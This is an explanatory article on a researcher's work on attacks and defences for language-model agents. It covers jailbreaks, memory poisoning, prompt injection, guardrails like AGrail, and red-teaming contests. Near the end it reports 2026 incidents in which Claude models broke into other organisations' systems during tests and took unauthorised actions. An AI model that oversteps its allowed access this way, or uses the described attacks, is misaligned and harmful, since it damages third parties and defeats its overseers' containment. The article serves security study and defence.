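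Xiao has since co-written a more cautious paper, *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026). Xiang and colleagues argue that strictly separating planning from outside data is too brittle for many real tasks. For example, an agent that fixes software has to revise its plan based on error logs, even if an outsider could have written part of a log. The 2024 system is less rigid than some because it plans one step at a time, but its planner can't read an untrusted log either. Xiang and colleagues would let a language model judge some plan changes, as long as it sees a structured summary of the change instead of the raw text, and would leave ambiguous cases to people. They accept that this rules out a complete formal guarantee, and aim to make attacks harder instead.

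They also criticise the benchmarks. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular benchmark, require the agent to change its plan or its permissions, and all the benchmarks they discuss use fixed attacks. A rigid defence can therefore look safer and more useful than it is, and the same doubt applies to the 0% above.

### Attack and defence in the same laboratory

Xiao's slides give no rule for dividing effort between attack and defence. The closest thing to one is an ethics statement in the abstract for the same tutorial, *Combating Security and Privacy Issues in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024). In it, Chen, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the attacks could lead models to behave harmfully, and say that the security parts will "focus on defense and detection methods". All seven presenters share that statement, and Xiao's own slides only partly follow it. Most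 of his slides on prompt injection are about defence. For ordinary jailbreaks, he has many slides on attacks, including AutoDAN-Turbo, and only one on defences, which names three papers by other researchers.

Schmidt Sciences also puts attack first in its description of Xiao's AI2050 fellowship project. It lists automatic red-teaming tools, then says Xiao will "additionally" explore "principled methods" of making AI systems more secure. But this is the funder's description of planned work. Schmidt Sciences doesn't define "principled". The information-flow system probably qualifies because it rests on a proof, and FATH probably doesn't.

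SaFoLab's news list includes five papers at NAACL in March 2024, of which three were about attacks, one was a defence and one was about fingerprinting models. That September, NeurIPS accepted both BackdoorAlign and AgentPoison, an attack on agents. The entries for January 2025 include AutoDAN-Turbo but also several defences, such as AGrail, a guardrail for agents. The laboratory seems to work on both attacks and defences at once and to have moved somewhat towards defence. The list can't show how Xiao himself ranks them, because his students and co-authors also choose topics.

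The laboratory also competed as an attacker in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest between university teams over the safety of AI coding assistants. Amazon Science's *Team SaFoLab* lists Xiao as faculty adviser. Xiaogeng Liu, the first author of AutoDAN-Turbo, led the team, and Jiongxiao Wang, the first author of BackdoorAlign and FATH, was a member.

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which five teams built automatic attackers and five built coding assistants on the same Amazon model. In each tournament, every attacker had 200 conversations with every defender, each with up to five prompts. An attacker won a conversation by getting insecure Python code or help with a cyberattack. The organisers marked attackers down for repeating the same trick and defenders for making their assistant less useful, so a defender couldn't win by refusing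 everything. From the second tournament on, attackers also got 200 unscored practice conversations with each defender, and their programs could adapt to what they found, which made this a harder test than a fixed benchmark.

SaFoLab was one of four attacking teams in the final, according to Czech Technical University's *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Purdue University's team won on the attacking side and named a team from Nova University Lisbon as a runner-up. The entry shows that the laboratory is good at attacking, but it is weaker evidence that Xiao prefers attack, because Amazon selected the teams for each side.

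### The charge that red teaming studies the wrong problems

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming research has the wrong priorities. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. They want researchers to test products against clear safety rules instead of abstract ideas of harm, to study what real attackers would do, and to look beyond the model to the system around it. They criticize the field in general and do not single out Xiao.

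The complaint fits AutoDAN-Turbo fairly well, since it was allowed many attempts at each request and its success rate measured harm in general, not breaches of a product's rules. A company that noticed a customer making so many attempts could ban them, so Wang, Knight and colleagues say that realistic attacks on a closed model should assume a limited number of queries. They also distrust headline success rates. A tester who finds one jailbreak that works and then stops will report that the model fails 100% of the time. If the tester also tries 99 that don't work, the figure drops to 1%, even though the model is just as vulnerable.

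Xiao could reasonably reply that a developer testing its own model wants to find weaknesses before anyone else does, and has no reason to limit its own queries. Banning users also comes too late if a single answer could cause a catastrophe, and Wang, Knight and colleagues agree that refusals matter most in such cases. A company also can't ban someone who has downloaded a model and runs it at home.

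The criticism applies less to Xiao's work on defence. BackdoorAlign defends against a paying customer of a fine-tuning service, and FATH against an outsider who can edit a web page but not the user's request. Real attackers can be in either position. The information-flow system controls what an agent does with files and email, whereas a jailbreak test checks only whether an answer is harmful. The Amazon contest also met several of the paper's requirements, since it had a specific product, stated rules for what counted as a failure, multi-turn conversations and a limit on queries.

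But Wang, Knight and colleagues use "system" more broadly than Xiao does, to include the users, the engineering staff and the tools that monitor a product after release. They want companies to watch whole conversations for harm that builds up slowly, identify users who keep making harmful requests, and patch new jailbreaks quickly. They also want red teams to try to get past the monitoring. None of the three defences does any of this. The information-flow system also assumes that the user is honest, which is reasonable for prompt injection, where the user is the victim. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the security monitor would label the harmful request as trusted.

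## Agents and the wider attack surface, 2025 to 2026

In 2020 Xiao asked whether deep learning was ready for us. He asked much the same about language models in the abstract of his May 2025 talk "Towards Secure and Safe LLM Agents": "is AI truly ready for safe, and secure use?" He gave the talk at a workshop of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. In the abstract he promised two principles, one for measuring how AI performs in the worst case and one for designing models that are secure and safe, but he didn't explain either. The first presumably covers the automated red teaming he had called for a year earlier.

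Xiao also wrote that securing AI "requires more than just focusing on model-level robustness", and that he would demonstrate weaknesses in the wider system. He wanted model and system protections to work together. Nicholas Carlini, by then at Anthropic, took a similar view in the workshop's keynote, which was about building security around a model that developers assume is vulnerable.

Xiao has continued to focus on agents since then. SaFoLab lists a discussion session on agent security at NeurIPS in December 2025. By January 2026, his SaFoLab biography listed his recent interests as computer-use agents, which operate a computer on someone's behalf, and embodied agents, such as robots, which act in the physical world.

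### One task, several ways in

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel. The agent reads several web pages, including guest reviews that anyone can write. It saves a few notes for next time, such as the user's budget, then sends the dates and a card number to a booking tool, which charges the card. A plain chatbot reads only what the user types, and the worst it can do is give a bad answer. With the agent, a stranger can write a review, the agent can save the stranger's text in its notes and read it again later, a compromised tool can return false information, and the booking spends the user's money.

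Memory matters because it lets an attack outlast the task. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, describes an agent's memory with two equations:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here τ_t is the record of session t, including whatever the agent read, and U is the process that updates the memory M when the session ends. When the user makes a new request, x_t, the retrieval process ρ selects the stored material, c_t, that seems relevant. If the agent reads a hotel review containing a hidden instruction, the instruction becomes part of τ_t, and U may store it in M. Months later, ρ may retrieve it during an unrelated task. The attackers in this benchmark can't alter the user's requests, the memory software or anything that tools return later.

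Developers can't solve this by telling agents to ignore every instruction they read. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark paper that Xiao co-wrote, argues that most instructions on real web pages are harmless and often necessary. For example, an agent can't book a room if it ignores a checkout page's request to log in first.

An agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. In the talk *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents* (2025), the computer scientist Kamalika Chaudhuri described a test of whether agents use only the private information a task requires. An agent needs a Social Security number to file someone's taxes, for example, but not to file their travel expenses. The agents leaked a lot of irrelevant sensitive information, and adding instructions to their system prompts didn't help much.

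### What the attack tests found

Xiao's group had tested the danger of stored material before the 2025 talk. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted false entries in the memories or reference databases of three agents, which handled driving, question answering and health records. Xiao was the third of five authors. The planted entries made up less than 0.1% of the stored material, and ordinary performance fell by less than 1%, so an operator would probably have noticed nothing.

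The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%. According to the introduction, the agents retrieved the planted material 82% of the time, and the attack achieved its final goal 63% of the time. The lower figure is a better guide to the harm. The attacker needs a way to add entries to the database, and the attack works only when a request contains a particular phrase. Adding entries is realistic if the database draws on pages the public can edit, but getting the phrase into a request is harder when the user is an innocent stranger.

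*Code Agent Can Be an End-to-End System Hacker* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), with Xiao as last author, presented a later benchmark for agents whose own users turn them against an employer. The team wrote 140 malicious tasks for agents that control a computer through typed commands. Of these, 40 gave only a harmful goal, 74 also specified a technique that real attackers use, and 26 required a complete intrusion from first access to final damage. The team ran five agents, using eight language models between them, on a simulated company network of three machines. They used fixed software checks to determine whether each attack had worked, which avoids the uncertainty of using another AI model as the judge.

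The command-line agent from the coding company Cursor had the highest average success rate on the 74 technique tasks, at 69.6%. The agent in Cursor's code editor had the highest average on the complete intrusions, at 34.6%. In many cases the agents carried out a whole intrusion without any jailbreak. The team repeated the benchmark with six agents and nine models in *Your Cursor is Not Secure*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

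Luo and colleagues conclude that such agents let even inexperienced people mount complex intrusions. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because three human experts helped write the tasks, and most tasks specified which techniques the agent should use. It does show that refusals were unreliable. Neither FATH nor the information-flow system would have helped, since both treat the user's request as trusted.

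Some agents avoid doing harm only because they aren't capable enough to carry it out. Chaudhuri's team built WASP, a test of prompt injection against web-browsing agents, and found that attacks often diverted the agents but that the agents then failed to finish what the attacker wanted. Chaudhuri called this "security by incompetence". *RedTeamCUA*, a benchmark with 864 test cases, showed the same pattern in computer-use agents. Agents attempted the attacker's task in as many as 92.5% of cases, but attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% of the time against OpenAI's Operator, the most secure agent tested.

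A low success rate can therefore mean either that an agent refuses the attacker's task or that it tries and fails. A more capable version may still refuse the task in the first case, but may succeed in the second. Developers need to report attempts as well as successes, or an improvement in the model's general ability will look like a sudden collapse in its security.

### AGrail: checking each action before it happens

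FATH and the information-flow system defend against prompt injection. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which Xiao's group presented at the ACL conference that year, reviews each action an agent proposes, whatever the reason for it. It was designed to avoid two common failures. Rules that people write in advance miss risks nobody thought of, and a language model that invents its own rules tends to block harmless actions.

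Their example is an agent that moves a file to another folder, as its user asked. If that folder already holds a file with the same name, the move will overwrite it. The command looks harmless, so a filter that checks only the command would let it through.

To check the move, AGrail first has a small model describe it in plain language, then uses the description and the command together to look up similar actions in its memory. A language model called the Analyzer revises the safety checks stored with those actions, merges duplicates and adds new ones. It works from three general aims (keeping information confidential, intact and available) and any rules from the agent's operator. A second copy of the same model, the Executor, then deletes checks that are redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate work. It settles each remaining check by reasoning or by running a tool, which in this case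 looks for an existing file at the destination. AGrail blocks the action if the Executor finds it unsafe, and saves the revised checks for next time.

In simplified form, each round is:

m(t+1), S = F(m(t); request, action, surroundings, rules, tools)

F stands for the two models working together, m is the memory of checks and S is the verdict. The models stay fixed, so all the learning takes place in m. To test whether the memory improves, the team filled it with irrelevant and redundant checks and gave AGrail the same action repeatedly. The stored checks moved towards the correct set and settled after about four rounds.

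The main test used Safe-OS, a set of normal and harmful situations for agents that control an operating system. The table shows the share of normal actions each guard allowed and the share of attacks it missed. The last column covers actions that, like the file move, are harmful only because of their surroundings.

| Guard | Normal actions allowed | Prompt injection missed | Sabotage missed | Harm from surroundings missed |
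|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a safety prompt | 50.0% | 14.3% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-4o with a safety prompt | 52.4% | 61.9% | 7.7% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 100% | 55.2% | 100% |
| AGrail using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.6% | 0% | 3.8% | 5% |
| AGrail using GPT-4o | 95.6% | 0% | 4.0% | 10% |

The first column matters as much as the others because users will switch off a guard that blocks half of an agent's legitimate work. Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, had the opposite problem and let every prompt injection through.

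AGrail did less well on the web. One set of attacks uses hidden page elements to trick an agent into leaking personal data. AGrail with Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 28% of one version of this attack, the same share as Claude with only a safety prompt. GPT-4o with a safety prompt missed 16%. AGrail again interfered less, allowing 86.7% of normal actions, while the two prompted models allowed 56.7% and 66.7%.

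The memory helped weaker models most. On a test of safety rules for web agents, learning during the test raised accuracy from 95.6% to 99.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 67.9% to 84.1% with the much smaller GPT-4o mini. The smaller model's results also depended heavily on the order of the cases, so a company that chose a cheaper guard would get a less predictable one.

Luo and colleagues name two limits. They used ordinary models that weren't trained as guards, and AGrail relies mostly on reasoning because few security tools for agents exist. The Safe-OS attacks also weren't adaptive, since the team based them on attacks that had already worked against GPT-4 agents. And because AGrail keeps a memory, an attacker who persuaded the Executor that a useful check was redundant might weaken the guard for later tasks as well. The experiment with irrelevant checks suggests that AGrail recovers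 from random clutter, but recovering from deliberate attempts to mislead it is much harder.

Xiao has since worked on another defence against injected instructions, *ROPE* (Routed Origin Policy Enforcement) (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). As the name suggests, it ties an agent's permissions to where information came from, which is closer to the information-flow system than to AGrail.

### The 2026 incidents

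In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had broken into real computer systems without an outside attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

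Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. One outside partner had built all four tests, so the cases are weak evidence of how often models would do this elsewhere.

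Here the models misbehaved and the containment around them was faulty, whereas Xiao's papers deal with a person who hides an instruction, poisons a memory or misuses an agent. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions. Testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a faulty connection can't explain that incident.

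The incidents support Xiao's view that a model needs protection around it, since a working barrier would have contained all four. They give less support to his group's specific defences. The information-flow system keeps untrusted text away from the planner, but in these cases the planner itself was the problem. AGrail fits better because it judges actions regardless of their cause, though a guard given the same false description of the test might have approved the break-ins. The models were also skilled enough to complete them, so Chaudhuri's "security by incompetence" no longer offered much protection.

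In October 2026, 420 scientists responded to failures of this kind at several organisations with *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They included deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and dozens of Canadian academics, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). The signatories argue that better alignment and stronger containment are both necessary, and that future incidents will be far more damaging without immediate changes.

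The letter makes three recommendations. Organisations that build, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should contain them securely and, at first, disconnect them from the internet by default. An international body should set standards for containment methods that allow more access, and keep a record of failures. Organisations should have to report security incidents in which containment fails, and the reports should eventually become public.

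Disconnecting a model from the internet is practical in a laboratory test but would make the hotel-booking agent useless. For models that need the internet, the signatories want the range of permitted actions to depend on how well people can predict the model's behaviour, and they concede that this balance is very hard to find. Xiao faces the same tradeoff in his research on agents, although he mostly studies outside attackers.

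### What could anyone prove about an agent?

AGrail offers evidence of the practical robustness that Xiao aims for, but no provable guarantee. In one test of 80 attacks on web agents, AGrail with Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed none. But a guard that misses about one attack in 27 would still have a 5% chance of catching all 80, if the attacks were independent. Using this result to estimate future performance also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, and a competent attacker will look for different ones.

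A guarantee has to cover every attack of a stated kind, so the smoothing certificate for images is little use when an attacker can rewrite a whole web page. Researchers can more easily prove guarantees about the ordinary software around the model, as Wu and colleagues did when they showed that untrusted text can't change their agent's plan. Northeastern University's *Security of LLM Agents* describes another such system, ACE. It checks a plan against the user's rules on where information may flow before the agent carries out the plan, then enforces barriers between applications while the plan runs.

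For the hotel booking, such a rule might allow the card number to go only to the booking tool. Software can check each step of the plan and reject any that would send the number elsewhere. If the software works correctly, the rule holds whatever a malicious review contains. It doesn't stop a false review from steering the agent to a bad hotel, and it doesn't help if the booking tool itself is malicious.

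Li also hopes to prove, under certain constraints, how well a set of red-teaming methods covers the possible attacks. The proof would apply only to attacks that fit those constraints.

It is less clear how much usefulness an agent loses in return for a guarantee. CaMeL, a defence from outside Xiao's group, also separates the agent's plan from untrusted data. *AgentDyn* acknowledges that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark and remained useful. But few of AgentDojo's tasks require a change of plan, so the result is weak evidence that CaMeL could complete a hotel booking interrupted by an unexpected login page.
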